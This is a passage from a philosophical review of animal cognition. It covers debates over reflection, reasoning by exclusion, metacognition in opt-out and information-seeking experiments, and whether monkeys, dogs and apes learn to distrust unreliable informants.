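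Hofmann also thinks that children and animals can be rational without reflecting, but he doubts that undermining defeaters could lead them to reflection. He constructs an argument on behalf of the reflectivists, and then rejects it:

1. To respond to reasons, a creature must be able to form beliefs for reasons.
2. It must also be able to give up beliefs in response to undermining defeaters.
3. To do that, it must have the concept of belief.
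4. So a creature that lacks the concept of belief cannot respond to reasons.

Hofmann denies the second premise. Rational action requires well-founded beliefs, so a creature that could not form beliefs for reasons could not act rationally. Being able to discard beliefs whose grounds turn out to be bad is useful, but a creature can manage without it. Many beliefs go out of date by themselves. Liz hears the doorbell while on the phone and believes that someone is at the door now, and the belief lapses when the moment has passed. Other beliefs give way to overriding evidence, as when Shahid opens the door and sees nobody there. According to Hofmann, children start at this unreflective level and reach the reflective one later, when they acquire the concept of belief and can use evidence about the quality of their evidence.

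Hofmann is less sure about the third premise. A creature could in principle be disposed to stop relying on a thermometer whenever a red light came on, without any concept of belief, but he finds it hard to see how a human child could acquire such a disposition. Suppose a child has learned to trust a thermometer that shows either "okay" or "too hot to touch", and a parent tells her to ignore it when the red light is on. She ought to stop forming beliefs from the reading. But without a concept of belief, he thinks, she might just as well take the light to mean that the reading is false, and conclude from "okay" that the object is too hot to touch. Trial and error would not obviously help, because she could still end up treating the light as an overriding defeater.

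But trial and error might help if the thermometer's record was mixed. If, when the light was on, things turned out too hot about half the time whatever the thermometer read, a child would be wrong as often by believing the opposite of the reading as by believing the reading, so she would do better to ignore it and test with a fingertip. That is the right response to an undermining defeater, and she could learn it without the concept of belief.

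This helps Melis and Blakey less than it seems to. The child may have learned only that the reading is no guide when the light is on, and adjusted her behavior without judging the reading to be bad evidence. Hofmann remarks that if a creature can form beliefs for reasons without reflecting, it should also be able to give them up without reflecting. If so, Melis and Monsó are wrong to think that every proper response to an undermining defeater is a case of reflection, and they have to rely on how a creature extends its distrust to new settings.

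Some undermining defeaters seem to require the concept of belief. Hofmann mentions a detective who learns that he is too sleepy to reason properly. The clues are sound, so to respond well the detective has to think about how he reached his conclusion. Melis and Monsó avoid such cases by concentrating on unreliable sources and misleading evidence, but an animal that could distrust a source might still be unable to doubt its own reasoning.

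### Whether apes can think "not" and "or"

A creature can think that a source is unreliable only if it can have propositional thoughts, which are thoughts that something is or is not the case. Melis and Monsó take reasoning with "not", "or" and "and" as a clear sign of such thoughts. For instance, thinking that the phone is not on the table requires thinking of the phone as lacking a property, which they believe perception alone cannot represent.

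The usual test uses two cups. Call (2004), in *Inferences About the Location of Food in the Great Apes*, tested 30 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans by hiding food in one of the cups. When he let them see inside only the empty cup, or shook only that cup, the apes as a group chose the other. They seemed to reason that the food was in A or B, that it was not in A, and that it was therefore in B. Hill, Collier-Baker and Suddendorf (2011), in *Inferential Reasoning by Exclusion in Great Apes*, point out that the chimpanzees succeeded only when they could see that a cup was empty, while one bonobo and two gorillas also seemed to infer where the food was when a shaken cup made no sound.

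Later experiments make it unlikely that apes pass simply by avoiding a cup they have seen to be empty. In *Inferences by exclusion in the great apes* (2006), Call hid a banana piece under one container and a grape under another, then took out one of the foods and showed it to the apes. They never saw an empty container, but still tended to choose the one with the remaining food. In *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes' responses* (2022), Call hid food in one of a pair of cups, then let the apes choose between a cup from that pair and a third cup that had never held food. They preferred the cup from the pair if he had shown them that its partner was empty, but not if he had shown them that its partner held the food.

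Bermúdez and the philosopher Michael Rescorla have proposed subtler alternatives. According to Bermúdez, the ape represents food as absent from one cup and is disposed to expect it to be present in the other. "Absent" and "present" are opposites, so the ape needs no general concept of negation. In Rescorla's account, the ape has something like a mental map with a probability attached to each location, and finding one cup empty raises the probability for the other. Melis and Monsó answer with Tyler Burge's argument that apes reason by exclusion about where things are, what causes what and whether hidden objects still exist, so Bermúdez has to supply a new pair of opposites for each subject. This is a fair objection to Bermúdez but a weaker one to Rescorla, because the same rule for updating probabilities could apply to many different maps.

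Brian Leahy and Susan Carey (2020) doubt that apes, or children under about four, represent "or". They suggest that a creature without words such as "maybe" guesses where the food is and treats the guess as fact. If the guess is wrong, it guesses again. Such a creature would pass the two-cup test, but it should have trouble telling a certain reward from one it has only guessed at. Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023), in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*, looked for this difficulty in chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Sixteen animals began the study and 13 completed the first four experiments.

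| Task | What the chimpanzee saw | Logical choice | How often chimpanzees made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cups, one piece of food | One cup was empty | The other cup | 95% |
| Three cups, with one piece in a single cup and one in a pair | Nothing more | The single cup | 51% |
| Two pairs of cups, with one piece in each pair | One cup was empty | The other cup in that pair | 48% |
| Two pairs of cups, with one piece in each pair | The experimenter took food out of one cup | Either cup in the other pair | 85% |

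Leahy and Carey's account predicts the figures near 50 per cent. On this account, the animal guesses which cup of a pair holds food, treats that guess as being as certain as the food it can be sure of, and picks between the two at random. But the grouping of the cups affected the chimpanzees' choices. When the four cups were not in pairs, so that an empty cup revealed nothing special about its neighbour, they chose that neighbour only 29 per cent of the time. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees were probably not reasoning deductively, but left open whether they were guessing in the way Leahy and Carey describe, keeping track of broad locations or updating probabilities.

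Guessing now looks like the weakest of these explanations. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let nine chimpanzees choose one of two cups, one of which held a grape, and then offered half a grape in exchange for the chosen cup. On average, the chimpanzees took the half grape about 11 per cent of the time if they had seen where the whole one went, and about 53 per cent if they had not. An animal that treated its guess as fact would have refused the trade in both cases. In a later version, the experimenter removed the other cup and showed what was in it before offering the trade. The chimpanzees took the half grape in about 13 per cent of trials if that cup was empty, and in about 71 per cent if it had held the whole grape. So they understood that the contents of one cup depended on the contents of the other. Jones and Call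 say that the chimpanzees could have used deduction or adjusted a probability, and that they can't tell which from this task.

The same researchers tested 19 apes of four species with two pairs of cups. Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, report that a young orangutan did very well when she could search twice. After finding an empty cup she moved to the other pair only 8 per cent of the time, but after finding food she moved 89 per cent of the time. This is the right policy if there is one piece of food in each pair. The researchers then mixed in trials with both pieces in the same pair, so that an ape that found food should stay with that pair. The apes who had done best in the first experiment no longer responded correctly to the original arrangement. They may have been following a rule such as "move after a win", or they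 may have lost track of where the food had gone.

The newest experiments cover a wider range of problems. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* (2026) concerns the state of a hidden object, not just its location, and Burge's argument relies on this sort of breadth. The chimpanzees that covered both ends of a forked tube also seem to have kept two possibilities in mind at once.

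Melis and Monsó say that their view doesn't require a creature to grasp "or". To replace the belief that food is in a box with the belief that it isn't, a creature only has to consider the two possibilities one after the other. Children deny false statements at about two, roughly a year before they cope with "or", so they can do the first without the second. This is a good answer for overriding defeaters, but the right response to an undermining defeater is often to suspend judgement. A creature that could only settle on one possibility at a time would find that hard. It might drop its belief and have no view, but it could not treat the question as open.

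The trades for half a grape are therefore more important to the continuity view than Melis and Monsó's reply suggests. They indicate that a chimpanzee can be more or less confident about where food is, so it could become less confident on learning that its evidence was poor. But in all these experiments the animal learns about what is in the cups. An ape could reason perfectly from "not in A" to "in B" without ever considering whether the sign that led it to A was reliable.

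## Whether animals that act on uncertainty are thinking about their own thoughts

The chimpanzees that took half a grape instead of guessing for a whole one acted as if they knew that their guess could be wrong. Psychologists have offered animals similar choices since the 1990s, in two main kinds of test. An opt-out test lets the animal decline a hard trial, often for a smaller but certain reward. An information-seeking test lets it look for missing information before it chooses. Several species decline trials and seek information at roughly the right times, and many researchers call this metacognition. But an animal could be unsure, and act accordingly, without thinking about being unsure.

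### Declining a hard test

David Smith and colleagues (1995) trained a bottlenose dolphin to press one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another when it heard a lower one. A third paddle let the dolphin skip the trial. When the tone was much lower than 2,100 hertz, the dolphin answered quickly and correctly. When it was only slightly lower, the dolphin made more mistakes, wavered between the paddles and often pressed the third one. The researchers had hoped such experiments would help settle whether animals are conscious, but Smith et al. (2019) recall that they instead spent years dealing with critics' simpler explanations.

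Robert Hampton (2001) tested the memory of two rhesus monkeys. Each monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen, and the test was to pick it out from four after a delay. On most trials, before the four pictures appeared, the monkey could choose whether to take the test. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining earned a food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than peanuts. On the remaining trials, the monkey had to take the test. Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on those they had to take. They also declined more often after longer delays, and on the occasional trials when Hampton had shown them no picture.

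To see why the difference in accuracy matters, suppose a monkey takes 100 tests, all after the same delay. It remembers the picture in 60 of them. In the other 40 it can only guess, and is right a quarter of the time.

| What the monkey does | Tests taken | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every test | 100 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 70% |
| Declines 40 tests at random | 60 | 36 + 6 = 42 | 70% |
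| Declines 32 tests it would have to guess and 8 it remembers | 60 | 52 + 2 = 54 | 90% |

Declining helps only if the monkey mostly declines tests for which it has forgotten the picture. It can't identify these tests by the length of the delay, because the delay is always the same. Something else must guide its choice, and the obvious candidate is whether it remembers the picture. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* notes that Hampton's monkeys stayed accurate at long delays when they were free to decline.

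The design works only if the animal sometimes forgets. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025), the experimenters adjusted each monkey's delay until the monkey got 45 to 70 per cent of its answers right, adding four seconds after a session above this range and subtracting two after a session below it.

Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal (2007) used a similar design with rats. The rats heard a noise lasting between two and eight seconds and pressed one lever if it was short and another if it was long. According to Crystal (2019), a correct answer earned six pellets, declining the test earned three, and a wrong answer earned none. The rats declined more often when the noise's length was close to the boundary between short and long. Accuracy fell on these hard tests, but it fell further when the rats could not decline.

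With these rewards, declining brought the rats no extra food on average. A rat that had no idea which lever was correct would be right about half the time, so it could expect three pellets from guessing too. Declining gave it a certain three pellets instead of a gamble between six and none. An animal aware of its uncertainty might do this, but so might one that simply dislikes risk.

### Looking before choosing

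Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter (2001) hid food in one of two or three tubes for chimpanzees and orangutans, and stickers for children aged two and a half. The participants only sometimes saw which tube the reward went into, but they could always bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. Most of the apes and children looked more often when they had not seen where the reward went. Unlike the opt-out tests, this test required hardly any training.

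Call (2010) found that apes' looking depended on what they had to gain, which suggests that they do not simply look around whenever there is food about and stop when they see some. In their review, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) describe how apes that already knew where the food was looked less when looking took more effort, while apes that did not know went on looking. Apes that could use sound to locate food looked less after hearing it rattle in a tube. When the food was especially good, apes checked more often even if they had seen where it went, much as a traveller may check that her passport is in her bag although she remembers packing it.

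This extra checking has at least two simpler explanations. Subias and colleagues point out that apes may just enjoy looking at good food. Or an ape's expectation that the food is in a particular tube may be slightly less than certain, in which case checking is worth more when there is more to lose. The second explanation requires an expectation that comes in degrees, but not a thought about that expectation.

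In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (2024), the same researchers took the tube test outside the laboratory and found that the effort of looking and the value of the food influenced the monkeys' searches. Tufted capuchins, a South American monkey, have done less well. They look into tubes more when they lack information, but in one study they also looked into transparent tubes and into bent ones that could not have shown them anything. Other experiments have found that apes seek information when their second view of some food conflicts with their first, and that infants seek it by asking an adult for help.

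*Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* proposes a stricter test of whether an animal searches for the particular information it lacks. For instance, an animal that knows where the food is but not whether its tool works should inspect the tool. This would show that the animal isn't just restless when unsure. It would still leave open whether the animal is thinking "I don't know whether this works" or only wondering whether it works.

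### Learning from food and timeouts

The simplest explanation of opting out is that animals learn which response has the best results in each situation. Mike Le Pelley (2012) simulated this learning for monkeys judging whether a pattern of dots on a screen was sparse or dense. In models of this kind, each response to a given pattern becomes stronger when food follows and weaker when a timeout follows, and some of the change spreads to similar patterns.

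Suppose food is worth 1 to the animal, a timeout −2 and declining 0. For an easy pattern that it classifies correctly 95 per cent of the time, answering is worth 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 on average. For a pattern near the dividing line that it gets right 55 per cent of the time, answering is worth 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35. The animal will learn to answer the first and decline the second, and it need not monitor anything about itself to do so.

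Such a model can also explain why animals do better on tests they choose to take. A 4.4-second noise does not seem equally long to a rat every time. When it seems clearly long, the rat takes the test and is usually right. When it seems middling, the rat declines if it can, and often makes a mistake if it can't. Higher accuracy on chosen tests therefore suggests that the animal's choice depends on some internal state that varies from trial to trial, but in the rats' case that state could just be how long the noise seemed.

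Smith and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of learning by delaying the feedback. In an experiment published in 2006, a monkey received nothing until the end of each block of four trials, when it got all its food and then all its timeouts, so it could not tell which answer had earned which result. It still declined trials it found difficult. But this procedure still gave the monkey some feedback, since a block with more correct answers ended with more food. Le Pelley's simulations reproduced the monkeys' behaviour in such experiments without giving the simulated animal any knowledge of its own uncertainty.

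Transfer to a new task is harder to explain. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace (2007) taught two rhesus monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks, such as picking out the longest of several lines. They then gave the monkeys a memory task, in which each monkey saw six pictures and had to find one of them among nine. After answering, the monkey bet by touching one of two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward only if the answer was correct, while the low-confidence icon always brought a small one. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors, although they could not have known from their training with lines which pictures they would remember.

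The animals may have carried over a rule based on their own behaviour, such as "bet low after answering slowly". Hampton does not count the use of such cues as evidence of metacognition, because an onlooker could use them too. In a later experiment that Subias and colleagues describe, monkeys ignored their own reaction times when betting, and began to rely on them only when the researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. Another monkey opted out appropriately when magnetic stimulation of its brain had interfered with its memory, although nothing on the screen could have revealed the interference. Monkeys can also judge how well they remember the order of events. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, they saw a series of images and then had to pick which of two had come first. They declined the test more often when the two images had been close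 together in the series, and again did better on tests they chose to take.

According to a review by Subias and colleagues, researchers now agree that simple associative learning cannot fully explain the behaviour of apes and macaques. That seems right for the memory and transfer experiments but is much less clear for the rats. They add that people often rely on outside cues when they judge their own knowledge, so an animal's use of such cues does not prove that it lacks metacognition.

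### Weak beliefs and risky choices

An animal can do more than follow learned associations without thinking about its own thoughts. Carruthers (2004), in *Monitoring without metacognition*, objected that Smith's team had considered only two possibilities, learned responses to cues and awareness of uncertainty. He proposed that the animal thinks about what to do, but that its thoughts are only about the world.

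Carruthers developed this explanation in 2008 in terms of how strong an animal's beliefs and desires are. For the dolphin, it would go as follows:

1. When the tone is close to 2,100 hertz, the dolphin has a weak belief that it is the high tone and an almost equally weak belief that it is a lower one.
2. The dolphin wants fish and wants to avoid a timeout, so each of the first two paddles attracts it only as much as it believes that paddle to be the right one.
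3. Both paddles therefore attract it weakly and about equally.
4. The third paddle is sure to avoid a timeout, so it becomes the most attractive of the three.

Carruthers also suggested that some animals have a mechanism that holds them back when two options are almost equally attractive, and prompts them to look again or try something else. This would explain why the dolphin wavered. It would also be useful, because perception fluctuates and a tiny preference for one option may vanish a moment later.

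Carruthers argues in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* that a mechanism can respond to the strength of an animal's desires without being metacognitive, because a process can control another without being about it. Attention, for instance, affects what we perceive, but attending to a bird is not thinking about our perception of the bird. He treats Hampton's memory test in the same way. On his account, the monkey takes the test if an image of the earlier picture comes to mind and declines if none does. It can follow the rule "take the test only if *that* was on the screen", which refers to a picture and a screen but not to a memory.

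Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, put more emphasis on risk. People often decide by imagining an action and noticing how they feel about the likely result. A monkey facing a hard trial may imagine answering, foresee a dull timeout and prefer to move on. This explanation led to a prediction about capuchins, which had rarely opted out even when they got many trials wrong. Some researchers had concluded that capuchins lack metacognition, but Carruthers and his colleague Brendan Ritchie thought they might just mind risk less than macaques do. If so, they should opt out more when guessing is riskier. A guess in the original task had a 50 per cent chance of success. When researchers offered six options, which cut that chance to less than 20 per cent, the capuchins began to decline hard trials, though still not very often.

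A team that included Carruthers and Williams also tested people. They gave autistic and non-autistic adults an opt-out task like the monkeys' and, separately, asked them how confident they were in their answers. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. The autistic adults opted out as well as the others did, but reported their confidence less accurately. They also had more difficulty working out what other people think, and across all participants this ability predicted accuracy in the confidence task but not in the opt-out task. Carruthers had predicted this pattern some years earlier.

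If people had to think about their own uncertainty to opt out, we would expect those who opt out well to report their confidence well. The lack of correlation between the two abilities counts strongly against treating the monkeys' ability as a simple version of what people do when they say how sure they are. However, it cannot show that opting out involves no monitoring at all. Carruthers and Williams allow that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition, though they see little reason to believe it.

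On one account, animals search for information out of curiosity, which is an attitude towards a question. An ape that has not seen which tube food was hidden in is curious about *where the food is*, and this moves it to look until it finds an answer. It doesn't have to think that it lacks knowledge, just as a frightened animal doesn't have to think that it is afraid. Pigeons have repeatedly failed tests of metacognition, yet they will give up part of a meal to find out a few seconds early whether food is coming. Animals that give few other signs of monitoring themselves can therefore still want information, which makes looking into tubes weaker evidence of self-awareness than it first appears.

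In 2022 the two of them came to agree with their opponents in part. They still doubted that animals have even a simple model of their own minds, but they accepted that curiosity and failed attempts to remember involve a representation with the content *unknown*, and that animals respond to a signal of how much mental effort they are making. They count both the representation and the signal as modest metacognition, because each represents something about the animal's own thinking, though neither requires a model of its mind.

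### Feelings that evaluate thinking

The philosopher Joëlle Proust has long defended a view of this general kind, which she calls procedural metacognition in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019). If someone asks you the name of a film you saw years ago, you may feel that you know it before you can recall it, and so keep trying. Psychologists have found that such feelings depend on cues like how quickly something comes to mind and how many alternatives come with it. You are aware of the feeling but not the cues, and you can act on the feeling or ignore it.

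Proust thinks the feeling evaluates your thinking without representing it. It is closer to "this is difficult" or "this looks right" than to "I have a belief that may be false". Past successes and failures have tuned it, much as practice tunes a basketball player's sense that a shot is going in. An animal could acquire such feelings in the same way. It would need to learn roughly how well it does in a type of task, how its feelings on a particular trial relate to success, and how to weigh its confidence against what it could win or lose. Only the last depends directly on the size of the reward.

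In one of the experiments Proust discusses, rats judged which of two odours was stronger in a mixture. They could then wait several seconds for a possible reward or start a new trial. How long they waited depended on whether they had judged correctly, even when the mixture was the same, and the activity of about a fifth of the neurons recorded in one region of the frontal cortex predicted whether the choice was right. Proust concludes that the rats were not just responding to a learned value of the mixture. The results are good evidence against the simplest associative models. But a mixture may smell different on different occasions, so a rat that waits longer may only have had a clearer impression of the odour. This explanation is entirely about the odour, which fits Carruthers's view.

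Experiments that separate confidence from accuracy are better evidence for Proust. Subias and colleagues describe a memory test in which monkeys bet more or less confidently depending on the contrast of the pictures, although contrast did not affect their accuracy. If the monkeys had bet only according to whether they remembered, contrast should not have affected their bets. Carruthers could answer that sharper pictures leave more vivid images, which make success seem more likely. In another study, when researchers temporarily switched off small areas of monkeys' frontal cortex, the monkeys remembered as well as before, but their bets matched their memories less closely. Monkeys evidently need more than a memory to judge how reliable it is.

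The animal could still be responding to an estimate of its chance of getting food. Carruthers and Ritchie once asked whether an animal that feels uncertain feels bad about the likelihood of making a mistake or the likelihood of missing a reward. In almost all these tests a mistake means a missed reward, so it is hard to tell from the animal's behaviour. Proust's best evidence is that animals also want information for its own sake, which Carruthers accepts. If so, an animal could care about how its attempt to find something out is going, and not only about the food.

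Carruthers also objects that if monitoring without representing counts as metacognition, then so does much of what the brain does automatically, and the term is no longer interesting. For example, the brain adjusts a reaching arm by comparing where the arm is with where it should be. Proust replies that these corrections happen without the person's involvement, whereas a feeling of doubt is conscious and leaves the person free to decide what to do about it. This answers the objection for people, but it works for animals only if they too have conscious feelings of doubt. Proust infers that they do from similarities in brain structure and behaviour, but the experiments do not directly show it.

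Carruthers and Williams grant that animals can represent something as unknown, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "metacognition". Proust remarks that Carruthers's account of curiosity might come very close to hers if he added a measure of how uncertain the animal is. Proust and Carruthers both deny that a monkey needs to think "I am unsure" to decline a test.

### Being unsure and knowing why

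Even if an animal did think "I am unsure," it would not yet be assessing its reasons. Melis and Monsó believe that some animals can reflect, but they cite Hampton's monkeys, Foote and Crystal's rats and Call's apes only as examples of animals responding to evidence without reflecting on it.

Suppose the woman who heard a rattle is now unsure whether there is food in the box. Perhaps the rattle was faint, or she heard it yesterday and may be mixing up two boxes, or she has learned that there is a stone inside. She could feel equally unsure in all three cases. To assess her reason for belief, she has to connect her doubt with the rattle and consider why the rattle is a poor sign of food. A monkey can pass the opt-out tests without doing anything similar, because it only has to opt out when its confidence is low, whatever the cause.

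If Proust is right about where feelings of confidence come from, those feelings can also have little to do with evidence. The monkeys that were more confident about high-contrast pictures had not judged that contrast was a reason to trust their memories, and it wasn't one. Looking into a tube has more to do with evidence, since it gives an ape better evidence than it had before. But the ape can want to see where the food is without finding fault with what it has already seen or heard.

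## Whether animals can tell that a source of evidence is unreliable

An animal that distrusts an informant seems to find fault with its evidence, unlike an ape that looks into a tube. Melis and Monsó count proper distrust of a source as a simple form of reflection. In 2023 they knew of no experiment designed to test whether animals can do this, so they drew on experiments with monkeys, dogs and apes that researchers had designed for other purposes. Niederl and Virányi reply that even the most promising of these experiments cannot show that animals properly distrust a source.

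### Why the setting has to change

If a man keeps pointing a dog to an empty bowl until the dog ignores him, the dog may have concluded that he is unreliable. But Melis and Monsó point out that it could instead have thought "no food here" each time, felt frustrated and lost interest in following him. Neither the thought nor the frustration is about how good his pointing is as evidence.

This is why researchers look for an animal that immediately distrusts a source in a new setting if that source has misled it before, but still follows a reliable one. If a man has given a dog bad tips, only his first tip in the new setting counts as evidence, because the dog's response to later tips could be a reaction to being misled again there. The dog should also be tested with a second person whose tips have been good. If it ignores that person too, it may just be cautious in unfamiliar surroundings.

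It is hard to say how much the setting should change. If the man now points to a cup instead of a bowl, an old habit could easily carry over. If he warns the dog about a car, the dog might sensibly heed him even though it distrusts him about food, just as people who distrust a friend's taste in films still listen when she says the stove is on. So an animal that doesn't carry its distrust into a new setting may still have drawn a narrower conclusion about the source.

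### A monkey that gives false alarms

Vervets are small African monkeys with different calls for different events. A female that notices a neighbouring group often gives a long trill called a "wrr". If the encounter turns aggressive, she may give a "chutter", which sounds quite different. In an experiment published in 1988, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth hid loudspeakers near wild vervets in Kenya and repeatedly played one monkey's wrr when no other group was around. Allen (2013), in *Information and uncertainty in meerkats and monkeys*, recalls helping to plan the experiment. The researchers played a call only when the real caller was out of the listeners' sight, so finding enough suitable moments took days or weeks.

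The listeners soon reacted only weakly to the wrr. They also reacted weakly when the researchers then played the same monkey's chutter, as Cheney and Seyfarth (1996) report in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*. But the listeners still reacted strongly to a different monkey's wrr, according to Semioticon's *Probing Monkeys' Minds* (2023), so they had not just grown tired of wrrs.

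Many animals learn to disregard an alarm when nothing follows it. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm calls*, magpies that heard alarm calls without seeing a snake had become less vigilant by the eighth call. The vervets also extended what they had learned from one of the caller's sounds to another, the chutter, even though the experimenters had never played them a false chutter.

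*Great apes are sensitive to prior reliability of an informant* (Schmid, Karg and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless classes the vervets' behaviour as habituation, the fading of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. On this explanation, the habituation spread from wrrs to chutters because the two calls are so similar in meaning. Allen considers the related suggestion that the monkeys linked the two calls because both occur when groups meet. He replies that leopard and eagle alarms both occur when predators appear, yet habituation did not spread from one to the other. If the monkeys treat meetings with other groups as one kind of situation and meetings with predators as several, they must have learned which differences matter. This is a good reason to think vervets sort calls by what they are about, but a monkey could do that without judging whether a call is good evidence.

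The predator alarm result also makes it less likely that the listeners were judging the caller. After hearing one monkey's false leopard alarm many times, they ignored it, but they still reacted to her eagle alarm as if there were an eagle. A listener that thought she was unreliable would have had some reason to doubt her about eagles too, though it might still have looked up because ignoring a real eagle could be fatal. The vervets may instead have learned only that this monkey's calls about other groups mean nothing, much as a child might learn only that there are no sweets where Sam points.

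Semioticon describes a further experiment in which habituation transferred readily between vervets' and starlings' alarms for birds of prey. Distrust of one informant cannot explain a response that fades across the calls of two species. Something similar may have happened with wrrs and chutters, although that effect was limited to one caller. Other researchers tried a version of the 1988 experiment on meerkats and found that habituation did not spread from one call to another.

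Melis and Monsó accept that the vervets do not meet their standard, because the monkeys paid the chutter less attention but did not reject it outright the first time. Cheney and Seyfarth did not think that their monkeys reflected, and write in *Précis of How monkeys see the world* (1992) that monkeys may have beliefs but "do not know what they know". This does not refute Melis and Monsó, since a monkey could distrust another monkey's calls without examining its own mind.

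### A person who points to the wrong container

Akiko Takaoka and colleagues (2015) tested pet dogs, 34 of them according to My Modern Met's *Study Finds That Dogs Can Tell if Someone Is Untrustworthy*. In the first phase, a person pointed to whichever of two containers held food, and most dogs followed the pointing. In the second, the person showed the dogs what was in both containers and then pointed to the empty one. In the third, the same person pointed to the food again, but far fewer dogs followed than in the first phase. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a new person in the third phase, the dogs followed.

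The dogs' response to the new person shows that they had not lost interest in the game. Melis and Monsó suggest that the dogs may have been guided by a thought like "that particular informant is unreliable, but not this other one". However, the setting hardly changed between the second and third phases, which used the same containers, gesture and food, so the experiment does not include the test that Melis and Monsó themselves ask for.

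Schmid and colleagues think that the dogs learned too quickly for habituation to be the explanation, because they changed their behaviour after only two misleading points. But this speed is weak evidence against habituation, since a dog that has seen someone point just a few times may lose interest after two failures, which make up a large part of its experience with that person.

Other experiments suggest that dogs are not very suspicious. In *Domesticated Dogs' (Canis familiaris) Response to Dishonest Human Points*, dogs chose the container a person pointed to whether or not the person was honest, and whether or not they knew the person. Niederl and Virányi also cite a 2018 study by Dwyer and Cole, in which dogs tended to follow deceptive cues repeatedly even when they could see the food. Dogs may treat pointing partly as an instruction. If so, a dog that goes to the wrong container may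 be obeying the person rather than trusting them, and a dog that stays away may have stopped obeying without judging the person unreliable.

Melis and Monsó discuss a similar worry about vervets, whose leopard alarm might mean "go up a tree" rather than "leopard". They answer that monkeys that dismiss false alarms must associate the call with some belief about predators. This does not follow, because one can also learn to ignore orders that never lead to anything.

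### An informant who appears in two tasks

The experiment by Schmid and colleagues comes closest to a real change of setting. They tested 16 chimpanzees, 7 bonobos, 4 gorillas and 6 orangutans at Leipzig Zoo. In the first task, an experimenter hid food under one of two cups. He then looked under one of them, making an "mmh" and something like a chimpanzee's food call, and let the ape choose. He looked under the cup with the food when playing a reliable informant and under the empty cup when playing an unreliable one. In the second task, he sat between two objects hidden from the ape by barriers, turned to look at one and said "Oh!" The researchers recorded whether the ape turned its head the same way and whether it moved to look behind the barrier.

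Every ape met the experimenter as a reliable informant and as an unreliable one, on different days. Apes gradually stop following a person's gaze whether or not the person is reliable, so the researchers had 18 apes meet the reliable informant first and 15 meet the unreliable one first. They then compared how often the apes turned their heads in the right direction.

| Order | If apes only grew bored | If only reliability mattered | What happened |
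|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, then unreliable | Fewer turns in the second condition | Fewer turns in the second condition | Considerably fewer turns |
| Unreliable, then reliable | Fewer turns in the second condition | More turns in the second condition | About as many turns |

Schmid and colleagues conclude that both influences had an effect and that they cancelled each other out in the second group. The apes looked behind the barriers in a similar pattern, but rarely, perhaps because it meant leaving a man who was feeding them.

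This is some evidence that the apes' experience with the cups affected a different task, but it does not show immediate distrust. On the first trial, apes followed the unreliable informant's gaze about as readily as the reliable one's, and the difference was not significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in the first condition they met, before boredom could complicate the comparison. The effect appears only when the researchers compare the same apes over several days.

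Some details of the first task make it unclear what the apes had learned there. To go on to the second task, an ape had to choose the indicated cup at least six times out of eight with the reliable informant, and between three and six times with the unreliable one. An ape that chose it exactly six times would have qualified in both conditions. And because the unreliable informant always indicated the empty cup, the best policy was to choose the other one every time. An ape that did so would have failed the criterion. (No ape left the study for this reason, but three chimpanzees left because they kept following the bad tips even in their eighth session.)

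The apes also lost very little by choosing wrongly, since the experimenter gave them the food anyway after a short delay. This makes frustration a less likely explanation for the results, but it gave the apes less reason to care whether he was reliable.

The two tasks also overlapped, since in both the same man looked at something and made a sound. An ape might learn to ignore his gaze without thinking of it as poor evidence. Schmid and colleagues favour an explanation based on a general tendency to avoid information from an unreliable person. They point out that the effect extended to quick head turns, which apes seem to make automatically.

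### Lenses, mirrors and lids

People can also learn that their eyes are misleading them. Krachun and colleagues (2016) tested whether chimpanzees can distinguish how something looks from how it really is. In the lens test, a chimpanzee chose between a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. In the mirror test, it chose between two groups of grapes, one of which seemed to contain more grapes because it stood next to a mirror. In the colour test, transparent filters made boxes look a different colour. According to Melis and Monsó, every chimpanzee passed the lens test, but only some passed each of the other two. The experimenters suggested that some failed the mirror test because it took so long to set up that their attention wandered.

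Melis and Monsó think that a chimpanzee that passes the test may be thinking "the grape seems big". If it understands that things can differ from how they seem, it treats what it sees as evidence and judges that evidence to be misleading. It would then have an undermining defeater, a reason to distrust its own vision, which is closer to self-criticism than distrusting another person is.

Memory could also explain the chimpanzees' choices in the lens test. They could at first see which grape went into which box, so they may have remembered where the large grape was and relied on this memory over what they now saw. They would then have been choosing between two pieces of first-order evidence, which does not require thinking about lenses or appearances.

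In two other studies, apes had to apply their own experience of a barrier to someone else. Kano and colleagues (2019) gave great apes experience with either an opaque screen or an identical-looking see-through one. The researchers then tracked the apes' eyes as they watched a video of a person behind such a screen. Apes that knew the screen as opaque seemed to expect that the person couldn't see through it, and looked in different places from apes that knew it as see-through. Karg and colleagues (2015) let chimpanzees steal food from a competing experimenter. The chimpanzees preferred to steal from a container with an opaque lid over one with an identical-looking lid that they had found to be see-through.

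The setting does change in these studies, since the ape learns what it can see and then has to predict what someone else can see. The apes also didn't learn about the barriers by repeatedly trusting a bad source. Melis and Monsó attach particular importance to the stolen food. They think the chimpanzee identifies its own approaching hand as evidence for the competitor and judges that the competitor won't have that evidence.

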